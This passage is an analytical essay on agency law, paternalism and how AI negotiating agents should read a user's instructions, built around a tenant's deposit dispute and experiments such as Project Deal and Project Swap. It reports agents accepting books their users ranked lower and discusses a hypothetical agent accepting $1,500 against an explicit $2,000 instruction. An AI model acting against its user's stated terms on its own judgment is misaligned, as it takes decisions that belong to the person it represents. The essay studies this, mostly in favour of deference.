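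In *Makins v. District of Columbia* (2004), a lawyer settled without the client's authority. Brenda Makins had sued the District, her former employer, for sex discrimination. Her lawyer went to a settlement conference without her and agreed to $99,000 and a corrected personnel record. Makins refused to sign. She said she had told him she wouldn't settle unless she got her job back. The District argued that it was entitled to rely on her lawyer's agreement.

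The argument depended on apparent authority, which an agent has when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to believe that the agent may act. The D.C. Court of Appeals held that a client doesn't create this belief merely by hiring a lawyer and sending him to negotiate. The District would have needed some further sign from Makins herself that her lawyer could accept those terms.

English law gives the other side more protection. In *Waugh v. H.B. Clifford & Sons* (1982), solicitors for a firm of builders agreed to a settlement that the builders had told them to refuse. The Court of Appeal held that a solicitor conducting a case has apparent authority to settle it. The settlement therefore bound the builders, who could only seek compensation from their solicitors. Lawyers in both countries need their client's permission to settle, but when a lawyer settles without it, the loss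 falls first on the other side in Washington and on the client in England.

### Filling gaps and following instructions

General agency law also covers representatives who are not lawyers, such as brokers, employees and a friend who agrees to sell someone's car. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the main rules. Under section 2.01, an agent acts with actual authority if it reasonably believes at the time that the principal wants it to act that way. The agent must base that belief on the principal's "manifestations", meaning what she has conveyed to it by words or conduct.

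Section 2.02, quoted in a law-school text on Open Casebook, extends this authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, it should use her meaning. For example, if the tenant has told her agent that she owes $80 for a broken blind and that by "full deposit" she means the rest, she is asking for $1,920. If the agent doesn't know her meaning, it should read her words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and its duty to her.

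The casebook illustrates the limits with an instruction to fix a set of brakes. Ordering the necessary parts seems plainly incidental to the repair, while opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology does not. Even a small incidental act can have consequences the principal never considered. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which roofers ordered and opened packages of shingles with contract terms on the wrapping. The court held that the homeowners, by authorising the roofers to buy shingles, had also authorised them to accept the seller's terms, so the homeowners had to take their complaint to arbitration instead of court.

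An agent also needs to base its inferences on evidence about the Particular user it represents. In another Open Casebook example, an assistant buys his boss a $5 coffee at her expense because of something he read in a magazine. He probably lacks authority, since he relied on the article and not on anything she had said or done. An agent that accepted $1,500 for the tenant because tenants in general need quick cash would have the same problem. The tenant's own emails would be better evidence, because a reasonable agent may interpret an instruction in light of circumstances it knows about. But an overdraft warning from her bank can help the agent interpret her instruction only where it is unclear, and does not count as a new instruction from her.

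Section 8.09 requires an agent to stay within its actual authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions, with no exception for instructions the agent considers unwise. Section 8.11 also requires the agent to make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that she would want or that matter to the agent's work for her. An agent that discovers an instruction is costing the principal money should therefore tell her and let her change it.

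An agent's authority can end when circumstances change, even if the principal says nothing. Under section 3.09, it ends when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act. If the tenant had approved $1,500 and a reference, and her agent then learned that the next flat had gone to someone else, it should stop and check with her. The section doesn't allow the agent to choose a different deal.

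A principal who likes an unauthorised deal can ratify it, which means adopting it as though she had authorised it from the start. The tenant who needs both cash and a reference would probably ratify it, while the tenant who needs neither could refuse. The agent broke the same instruction in both cases and couldn't know in advance whether the tenant would ratify the deal.

### The deposit dispute under these rules

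The tenant's instruction was "Get my full $2,000 deposit back." A human agent given only this instruction could take some steps on their own but would have to consult her about others.

| Step | Without asking her? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the landlord about early payment or a reference | Yes | Asking commits her to nothing |
| Accept $2,000 within three days | Yes | It is what she demanded |
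| Accept $2,000 in three months | Doubtful | She set no date, but may not expect to wait that long |
| Tell the landlord that she is short of cash | Doubtful | She has not said that he may know |
| Accept $1,500 now and a reference | No | It contradicts the amount she gave |
| Turn down $1,500 and a reference without telling her | Doubtful | She has not considered this combination |

The last row depends on whether she has already rejected the offer. A lawyer could reasonably read her instruction as refusing only the $1,500. The early payment and the reference are new and might change her mind, so a careful lawyer would report the whole offer. An agent who is not a lawyer would probably have to do the same under the duty to inform.

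Section 8.05 forbids an agent to use the principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes or a third party's. It doesn't forbid telling the landlord about her overdraft to get her paid sooner, because that would serve her purposes. The agent would still need a reasonable belief that she wanted the landlord to know, and it is hard to see what would support that belief if she had mentioned the overdraft only to her bank.

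These rules favour the literal, inferring and asking agents in different situations. A representative must follow a clear instruction, may infer what the principal wants where the instruction leaves a gap, and must ask before agreeing to a settlement outside the terms the principal has approved.

### Who pays when software misreads its user

An AI agent can't owe the tenant any of these duties itself. Section 1.01 of the Restatement of Agency defines agency as a relationship that two persons agree to, and software isn't a legal person. It has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages, and nobody can sue it. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

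American legislators took the same view in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that 49 states have adopted. It calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent", but its official comments describe such a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. Under *Section 14* of the Massachusetts version, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI shopping agents can probably commit their users to purchases in this way. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) gives the example of an agent that fills a gap in its instructions and leaves its user paying for 100 self-heating mugs of matcha tea.

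The E-SIGN Act, a federal statute from 2000, is slightly more limited. According to Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), nobody can challenge a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Courts still have to decide when that condition holds.

UETA's rule about errors wouldn't help the tenant. It protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, if the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake and the individual reports it promptly. If the landlord typed $15,000 instead of $1,500 in a message to the tenant's agent, he might escape the deal. But when the tenant's own agent misreads her, she has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. She would generally have to show that she didn't bear the risk of the error, and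 that either the landlord caused it or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. A payment of $1,500 to settle a $2,000 claim looks like an ordinary compromise, so the landlord would have little reason to suspect an error.

Virginia law is more generous for dealings in software and other computer information. Under the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents*, a court may grant relief when a contract between electronic agents results from "electronic mistake". The statute does not cover rent deposits.

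In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what counts as a mistake when two programs trade with each other. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. To decide whether the winning side had exploited a mistake, the court looked at what that side's programmer knew and intended when he wrote the software. It found no such exploitation and held the exchange liable for reversing the trades. The programs were deterministic, so they always gave the same output for the same input. The court's approach would be harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer decides in advance how it will answer a landlord.

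The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, and its guide, UNCITRAL (2025), covers systems of both kinds. The Model Law has legal force only in countries that enact it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

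Article 8, which countries may choose to add, stops the other party from relying on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. During the drafting, delegates took unexpected actions to mean those with outcomes that the user would have refused or accepted only on fundamentally different terms. The tenant would struggle to meet both conditions. She might fairly say that she never expected the agent to go below $2,000, but the landlord would see only a counterparty accepting his offer. She would have a better case if the agent had settled for $15, or had told him earlier that it couldn't accept less than the full amount.

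The European Law Institute (ELI), which drafts model laws, has proposed stronger protection for consumers. Article 6 of its model rules on digital assistants requires a supplier to let consumers confirm a transaction or object to it, or opt out entirely (European Law Institute, *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, 2025). Article 22 limits a consumer's responsibility when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether this was fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned that some of the obligations could hold back innovation. The Commission has been considering its own options, including the UN model law and voluntary contract terms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*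 (2025).

Businesses can also divide the risk by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft, offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". The parties can compare the system's action with the purposes in their contract, with what they could reasonably expect, or with "the parameters or objectives set by the user". The last definition allows for both a demand and an interest. If the tenant were a business using these terms, she could set $2,000 as a parameter and a quick move as an objective. An agent that accepted $1,500 would breach the parameter, while one that held out for three months would defeat the objective. She would have to rank the two herself, because the definition doesn't.

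Under one version of the terms, a user who wants to reject an unexpected outcome must promptly notify the other side or lose the right to reject it. That could be hard on users who don't notice when their agent has done badly, as happened in Anthropic's Project Deal.

American courts have decided few cases about AI agents, according to Baker McKenzie. PYMNTS reports that a California statute, AB 316, took effect on January 1, 2026. It stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The tenant could invoke the statute if she sued the company behind her agent, and the landlord could invoke it against her if the agent harmed him.

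In March 2026 a federal court ordered Perplexity AI's shopping agent to stop logging into users' Amazon accounts, because Amazon had not authorised the access, even though the users had directed it. By June the order was on hold pending an appeal. If the ruling stands, a user's permission may not be enough to let her agent into the systems where the counterparty does business.

The same company may also supply agents to both sides of a negotiation. A human who represented both the tenant and the landlord would have to tell each of them, deal fairly with both, and disclose facts that would affect their judgment. These duties come from the agency relationship, so they don't automatically apply to a company that only supplies the software. But the ELI's consumer rules cover suppliers' conflicts of interest, and would require a supplier to warn users about trading partners it knows to be problematic.

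The tenant therefore probably has less protection with an AI agent than with a lawyer. If her lawyer accepted $1,500 without permission, a court that followed *Makins* would let her refuse the deal, and she could complain to the body that licenses him. If her software accepted it, she would probably have to honour the agreement and try to recover the $500 from the supplier, whose terms of service may exclude such claims. UNCITRAL's model law leaves her dispute with the supplier to other law. Apparent authority might still help her, since Baker McKenzie expects questions about what permissions a user gave an AI agent and how the other side understood its authority. If the agent told the landlord at the start that she had to approve any deal, he would find it hard to argue that its acceptance bound her.

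## Who should decide what is good for the user?

American lawyers must let the client decide whether to settle, even when they think she is making a mistake. Developers of negotiating agents don't have to follow that rule, and could build an agent that accepts whatever deal it judges best for its user. If its judgment were good, many users would end up better off. The objection is that such an agent would be paternalistic, interfering with a person's choices for her own good.

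Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* starts from John Stuart Mill's principle in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict an adult's freedom to protect other people, but not for her own benefit. Mill had laws and social pressure in mind. An agent that accepts $1,500 for the tenant uses a power she gave it and doesn't force her to do anything. But it binds her to a deal that her instruction ruled out and that she may be unable to undo.

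### Reasons to do what the tenant asks

Mill also argued on practical grounds that even an ordinary person knows far more about her own feelings and circumstances than anybody else can. The tenant's agent might see the overdraft warning from her bank without knowing that her sister has offered to lend her the money. The tenant also bears the $500 cost if the agent guesses wrong.

Some people want the thing they demand for its own sake. A tenant who feels cheated may want an admission or an apology. Another, whose landlord keeps the deposit of everyone who leaves the building, might want a public ruling that her neighbours can use as a precedent. If he quietly pays her $2,000, she gets everything she told the agent to get, but not the ruling she wanted. A third might simply want a court hearing where she can describe what happened and the landlord has to answer.

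These motives are common in some kinds of dispute. In a 1994 Lancet study, Charles Vincent, Magi Young and Angela Phillips surveyed 227 patients and relatives who were taking legal action against doctors. Besides compensation, many wanted an explanation, an admission of fault or assurance that the same thing wouldn't happen to others. Some may have given the researchers nobler reasons than their real ones, but it would be rash to assume that they all wanted only money.

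The argument from knowledge weakens as the agent learns more about the user. An agent that has read ten years of a user's messages may predict some of her choices better than she can. Another argument for deference is that the decision belongs to her, just as the decision to maintain his innocence belonged to Robert McCoy. On this view, even an agent that always chose correctly for the tenant would wrong her by choosing without her consent.

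### Reasons to look further

Her instruction may rest on a mistake, though. The tenant may believe that $2,000 is the most she can claim, when in Massachusetts, for example, a landlord who breaks the deposit rules can owe three times the amount. She may have typed the instruction in a rage just after her landlord insulted her. Or she may never have considered a reference because she didn't know he would write one.

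A user's mistaken demand can come from AI. According to Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers complain that clients who consult AI arrive with unrealistic expectations and inaccurate or irrelevant case law, which makes cases harder to settle. An agent that treats its user's figure as her considered judgment may be repeating a number she got from another chatbot.

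Mill allowed people to intervene when someone doesn't know the danger he is in. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. Holding out for $2,000 looks much more like crossing the risky bridge. The agent can't be certain that holding out will hurt the user, and it usually has time to message her.

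Dworkin's essay also considers people who consent in advance to being overruled. Odysseus knew the Sirens' song would overpower his judgment, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Similarly, a tenant who knows her own temper could tell her agent to take any offer above $1,400, whatever she says later. That seems acceptable because she chose the arrangement while calm. This reasoning does not justify an agent deciding by itself that she is too angry to be trusted.

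### Lawyers who assume the client wants money

Lawyers have argued over the same problem since at least the 1970s. Lehman (1979), in *The Pursuit of a Client's Interest*, attacked the idea that a lawyer is merely an instrument of the client's purposes. A lawyer can be an instrument only if the client arrives with settled preferences, and Lehman thought most clients don't. A man who says he wants a divorce may feel trapped and hurt, and see no other way to come to terms with his wife. If his lawyer could somehow restore the marriage, it would be foolish not to do so just because he had asked for a divorce.

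Lehman argued that lawyers assume their clients have the aims everyone is supposed to have, such as more money, less delay and staying out of prison. He borrowed the point from William Simon, another legal scholar, who had written that lawyers invent a standardised person and act for that person instead of the actual client.

Lehman's father-in-law, the lawyer Charles Wooster, advised a married couple who wanted to make a large gift to a friend who had cared for them. He told them to wait until the following year, when the tax would be lower. In January, before they had made the gift, both died in the same accident, and the friend got nothing. Another lawyer in the family said, "Those are the breaks," which seems fair to Wooster, since he couldn't have foreseen the accident. But the couple had wanted to be generous, and his advice turned that wish into a plan for saving tax.

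A friend of Lehman's avoided lawyers because she feared one would talk her into delaying the sale of her house. She was a 54-year-old widow recovering from alcoholism, and the house had become a burden and perhaps a threat to her sobriety. If she waited until she was 55 to sell, she would owe no tax on a large gain. A lawyer who taught client counselling told Lehman that her fear was well founded.

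The literal agent and the inferring agent can both make this error with the tenant if they don't find out whether she cares mainly about the apology. The literal agent may hold out for $2,000 because it assumes more money is better, and the inferring agent may accept $1,500 because it assumes people with overdrafts need cash.

Asking the tenant doesn't remove the agent's influence either. An agent that asks "$2,000 later or $1,500 now?" has already implied that the dispute is about money. The teacher of client counselling, whom Lehman calls Doe, tried to protect his clients from this kind of influence by having them describe their plans in detail before he mentioned tax. Lehman thought this could at best lessen the problem, because clients find guidance in whatever a lawyer emphasises, and even in his silence. He thought the lawyer should instead be honest about his own view, for example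 by saying that the tax saving is real but that he would respect a client who ignored it.

Lehman's evidence is a few stories, and his remedy depends on the lawyer being wise. He writes that people say they want justice when they want love. That is sometimes true, but a lawyer who assumed it of every angry client would be hard to work with, and would probably be wrong more often than one who took clients at their word.

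### Helping the client decide

In *Legal Interviewing and Counseling* (1977), David Binder and Susan Price had already proposed a method, which they called client-centred, that relies less on the lawyer's wisdom. The lawyer and client list the options and then work through the likely consequences of each, including economic, social and psychological ones. The lawyer can better predict what a court will do, but the client usually knows more about how a result would affect her job or family, and only she can say how much those effects matter to her. The lawyer generally keeps his own preference to himself, at least until the client has worked through the options.

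For the tenant, the list might contain full payment in three months, $1,500 this week with a reference, and a claim in court. The agent could estimate the court fees and the landlord's likely response. The tenant would supply the facts about her sister's loan and say how she would feel about letting the landlord keep $500. Stephen Ellmann objected in 1987 that the method gives lawyers many ways to steer a client while appearing neutral, and his objection resembles Lehman's criticism of Doe. Still, the list gives the tenant options she didn't have when she wrote the instruction.

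Douglas Rosenthal found some evidence that clients do better when they take part in their cases. For *Lawyer and Client: Who's in Charge?* (1974), he studied about 60 people who had made personal injury claims in New York City and compared what each received with an expert panel's estimate of the claim's worth. Active clients tended to receive more, relative to the estimate, than those who left everything to the lawyer. They told the lawyer about special concerns, pressed him for attention, collected information or got a second opinion, for example.

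This study is small and can't prove that taking part caused the better results. Confident or educated clients may have been both more active and more persuasive as witnesses. But Rosenthal measured success in money, where a lawyer's expertise should matter most and a client's knowledge of her own feelings least. If leaving everything to the expert were ever the best policy, it should have produced the best results on this measure.

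He also explained why a lawyer who understands the client might still favor a quick settlement. Personal injury lawyers usually take a share of what they recover rather than charging by the hour. Suppose a lawyer who takes one-third can settle today for $9,000, or work another 40 hours and get $12,000. The extra work brings the client $2,000 and the lawyer $1,000, or $25 an hour. The lawyer may sincerely come to believe that the client would be happier putting the case behind her. A company that charges a flat fee for an AI agent and pays for the computing has a similar reason to end negotiations early.

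### Wants, values and interests

*Paternalism and the Legal Profession* (Luban, 1981) distinguishes between a client's wants, values and interests. A person's values are the wants she most closely identifies with, the ones that help make her who she is. Her interests are things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as money, health and freedom. Negotiation teachers use the word "interests" more broadly.

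Luban thought that a lawyer could sometimes be justified in putting a client's interests ahead of a mere want, but not ahead of her values. The tenant's need for cash might outweigh her demand for $2,000 if she insists on it only because she is annoyed today, but not if she insists because she has never let anyone call her dishonest. Luban's list of interests is close to the list of standard aims that Lehman complained about, so without the protection for values, a lawyer could overrule almost any client who cared about something other than money or staying out of prison.

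A want is hard to tell from a value, since both tenants would write "Get my full $2,000 deposit back." The person who classifies the demand is also the one considering overriding it, and he may find it convenient to call a tenant's principles a bad mood. Luban (2005), in *Lawyers as Upholders of Human Dignity (When They Aren't Busy Assaulting It)*, later argued that the moral foundation of the legal profession is the defence of human dignity, and a lawyer who dismisses a client's principles as a mood would plainly be failing to defend it.

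### Six things an AI could follow

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, drew finer distinctions in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), listing six things people might mean when they want an AI to do the right thing for them. The examples from the deposit dispute show how much these can differ.

| What the agent follows | What it might do for the tenant |
|---|---|
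| Instructions: what she tells it to do | Accept $2,000 in three months, since she set no date |
| Expressed intentions: what she meant | Press for $2,000 within a few weeks |
| Revealed preferences: what her behaviour suggests she prefers | Take $1,500 now, because she often pays fees to get money early |
| Informed preferences: what she would want if she were informed and rational | Take the deal she would choose after considering both offers |
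| Interests: what is objectively best for her | Take the deal that leaves her better off, whether or not she would agree |
| Values: what is morally right | Also consider whether she owes the landlord for damage |

Gabriel found problems with each of them. An agent that follows instructions too literally can give people what they asked for but didn't want, as happened to King Midas when everything he touched turned to gold. Behaviour is a poor guide when people act on bad information or have got used to having few choices. The tenant may hate paying fees to get money early but do it because she is always short of money. Informed preferences avoid that problem, but nobody can observe them, and a well-informed person can still want to harm someone else. People disagree about what is objectively good for a person, and more deeply about what is moral. Gabriel proposed looking for principles that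 people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, which helps more in deciding how AI should treat a whole society than in settling one tenant's deposit.

His list does clear up an ambiguity in the advice to serve interests and not demands. When Fisher and Ury tell a negotiator to ask why someone wants something, they mean that person's own reasons, which belong in the first four rows. An agent can look for the reasons behind the tenant's demand without claiming to know better than she does what would be good for her. The agent becomes paternalistic when it moves to the fifth row. It can also be paternalistic in the fourth, if it predicts what she would choose after careful thought and then acts as though she had chosen it.

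### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and consider the user's immediate desires, final goals and unstated standards. Claude should also respect her autonomy and care about her wellbeing. In the deposit dispute, her immediate desire is $2,000 and her final goal may be to move into the next flat. An unstated standard might be that the agent shouldn't tell the landlord about her overdraft.

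In the programming examples, the user's final goal gives Claude a reason to speak up but much less licence to act. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but doesn't necessarily have to fix them. If the user wants the bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to do it the user's way.

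Anthropic wants Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as what she wants right now. It also describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. When a legal activity would endanger only the user, Anthropic thinks Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy.

### What OpenAI asks of GPT

OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that intent, but it also wants models to use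 good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation.

A passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises models that follow instructions only literally, because they fail in cases users didn't anticipate. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so substitutes its own judgment for the user's. GPT may consider how a user would respond to new information or a chance to reconsider. If a user is about to send an angry email that she might regret, GPT can point this out and help her reflect. But it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

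OpenAI relies on instructions partly out of concern about its own power. Its *our approach to the model spec*, written before the reorganisation, explains that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions at a very broad level. The same reasoning applies to a single user's good, since a model's ideas about what tenants need would affect everyone who uses it.

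Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the new Model Spec has a similar philosophy to the old one. He contrasts its rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. He mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give the model little help in difficult cases. That complaint seems to apply to the angry email, since almost anyone would want a moment to reconsider. The landlord's offer is harder because a sensible tenant could accept or refuse it.

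### The landlord's offer under both documents

If the landlord offers $1,500 this week with a reference, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably both want the agent to report the offer and explain why it might suit the tenant. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants GPT to check with the user when it finds an opportunity she might want. Anthropic's programming examples suggest much the same approach. If the tenant still wants the full $2,000, Claude and GPT may tell her why they disagree, but should then go back to the landlord with her demand.

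They might differ if the offer expires in an hour and she doesn't answer. OpenAI's rule against treating a prediction as a decision seems to mean that the agent could ask the landlord for more time but would have to let the offer lapse if he refused, even if it was 95% sure that she would have accepted. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh several considerations, so Claude might be more willing to accept without her answer if it knew she would lose the next flat without the reference. I would still be surprised if it gave up $500 that she had told it to recover, given how strongly the constitution favours a person's right to make decisions about her own life.

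The larger gap may be between the tenant and whoever built the app she is using. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic puts the user in sole charge. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI lets developers direct their own applications within limits it sets, and users direct the model's work within the developers' limits. Anthropic gives businesses that build on Claude a similar position, but doesn't let them turn Claude against their users' basic interests. A firm that sells a dispute-settling app could tell the model to favour quick settlements. It might believe that this is good for customers, but the tenant might never know about the instruction.

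Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

### How much the agent owes the landlord

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was also consulting law firms about how they pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair result. The article, which Colliander links to, relied on two people familiar with the company's thinking. Anthropic declined to comment, according to 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report. The company is also studying what norms models should follow when they bargain with each other, and how suspicious an agent should be of its counterpart.

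The example of lawyers may help less with fairness than the company hopes. The American Bar Association's preamble calls for lawyers to deal honestly with others when they negotiate, which restricts how they bargain but doesn't require an outcome that is fair to both sides. Anthropic's constitution similarly says that Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation but shouldn't represent that party's interests.

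An agent can depart from its user's stated preferences. 凤凰网科技 describes an experiment in September 2026 in which Anthropic employees ranked a list of books and sent agents to trade for them. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books that their own users had ranked lower so that every agent would get one. The users might well have approved, since they were colleagues and the stakes were small.

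Suppose the tenant needs quick cash but has no use for a reference. The landlord's offer is worth $1,800 to her, which is $200 less than full payment in three months, and it saves him about $480. An agent that gave their interests equal weight would accept, because their combined gain would be $280. A loyal agent would turn the offer down or ask for at least another $200. The tenant is free to give up the $200 if she thinks that would be fair, but the agent would have to ask her first.

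## How accurately can an agent learn what its user wants?

An agent that asks the tenant before settling still needs some idea of her priorities to decide which offers are worth exploring. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) point out in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* that an agent never observes a user's preferences directly. It infers them from her prompts, earlier conversations, past behaviour and demographic details. It can also interview her at the start or let her correct its description of her. All of these sources can mislead it.

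### Written instructions and past choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared what an AI model learns from a person's instructions with what it learns from her choices. They had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them, with real money at stake. The participants later made 13 new choices. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's instructions, another received her earlier choices, and each predicted her new choices.

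Claude predicted 65% of the new choices correctly when it knew nothing about the person. The copy with her instructions predicted 71% correctly, and the copy with her earlier choices predicted 74%. Out of 13 choices, the instructions added less than one correct answer, and all the earlier choices together added slightly more than one. Seeing just two of the harder earlier choices helped as much as reading the instructions.

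People seem to have left out things they could have written down. When Claude wrote the instructions from a participant's 13 choices, an agent that followed those instructions got 73% right. Claude's versions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own. Ellis and Huang describe a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and may get an extremely long layover because she didn't think to rule one out. The tenant similarly left out the date of payment.

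Some people were harder to predict, whether the agent had their instructions or their earlier choices. For example, a person might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The odds have the same ratio in both cases, so standard economic theory says she should choose the same prize. Each pattern of this kind in a person's earlier choices was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the agent with her instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with her choices. Such a person may value certainty in a way that is hard to explain in writing. That could matter in the deposit dispute, since the landlord's offer is certain and a court claim isn't.

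Past choices did well here partly because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. Few tenants have a record of settling deposit disputes, so the agent would have to work from a tenant's shopping or bank statements, where each choice also depended on what she could afford that day. The agent can't count on her to say which source suits her better, either. Among participants for whom one source worked better than the other, 56% picked the better one, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

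The two sources pointed to different choices in about a quarter of cases. When Ellis and Huang gave models both sources, Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. Ellis and Huang think the difference comes from how the companies train their models. If a tenant writes that she wants $2,000 but her history suggests that she'd take less to be paid sooner, whether her agent holds out for the full amount might therefore depend on which model she uses.

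### Project Swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the book exchange in which some agents accepted worse books for their users so that every agent would get one, tested how much an agent can learn from a short interview. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Each employee's Claude agent then bargained with the other agents on an open trading floor to exchange the book for another. Anthropic hoped each employee would get a book they enjoyed.

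Each employee also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic check how well the agent had understood that person's preferences. The agent's ranking put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as the employee's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But some of the improvement over guessing might come from knowing which books most people like rather than from what the person said. In the lottery experiment, Claude beat guessing by 15 points before it had learned anything about the person.

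The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because they lacked information about the users they represented. Bargaining skill can't make up for this and may do harm. Suppose an agent holds a book that its user would rank third, but believes she would prefer one that she would actually rank eighth. A skilled negotiator is more likely than a clumsy one to make the swap and leave her with the worse book.

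Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. A user who wants better deals may therefore gain more from a stronger model than from careful instructions on how to haggle, but the stronger model must still infer what she likes from only five minutes of conversation.

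Books may also be a hard subject for a short interview. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tested whether models could discover a user's hidden preferences through conversation. With three preferences to find, the models succeeded about 90% of the time when the topic was medical care but 20% to 50% of the time when it was shopping. The models were older and mostly small, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so current ones would probably do better. The gap between topics may remain, though, if people's medical concerns are more alike than their tastes.

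### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was an earlier, looser experiment, run in December 2025 and published the following April. Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The agents, each with a budget of $100, then traded on Slack, an office messaging service, without consulting anyone while bargaining or before closing a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should work with this little supervision in the real world.

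Most participants were satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service. But they could not easily judge how well their agents had done. Anthropic had secretly run three other versions of the market alongside the real one. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

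Participants rated Opus and Haiku deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Anthropic also asked them to rank everything they had bought and sold in each version of the market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

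Anthropic takes this as a warning that people with weaker agents may not notice that they are losing out. Another possibility is that they cared less about a few dollars than about which items they got. Prices measure how well an agent bargained, but not whether its user wanted the item. The rankings come closer to measuring interests, and the stronger model did not clearly do better on them.

Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem friendly to their colleagues. The hard bargainers sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the instruction's effect was no longer statistically significant. Hard bargaining also didn't help buyers pay less or make items more likely to sell.

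The agents could follow instructions about style. One man asked his to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout. But "negotiate hard" seems to have given an agent little it could use, whereas an asking price gave it a definite figure. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat at odds with research by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

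### The second snowboard

In Project Deal, Claude bought one participant the same model of snowboard he already owned. Anthropic was impressed that Claude had modelled his preferences so accurately from so little information, but acknowledged that a person probably wouldn't have bought a second one.

The agent was right that he liked the snowboard, since he had chosen the same one before, but a second was worth much less to him because he could ride only one at a time. Learning more about his taste would not have prevented the mistake. Seeing years of his snowboarding purchases, without a list of what he still owned, might have made the agent even more confident. It needed to know that he still had the first board, which he could have told it in a few words if asked.

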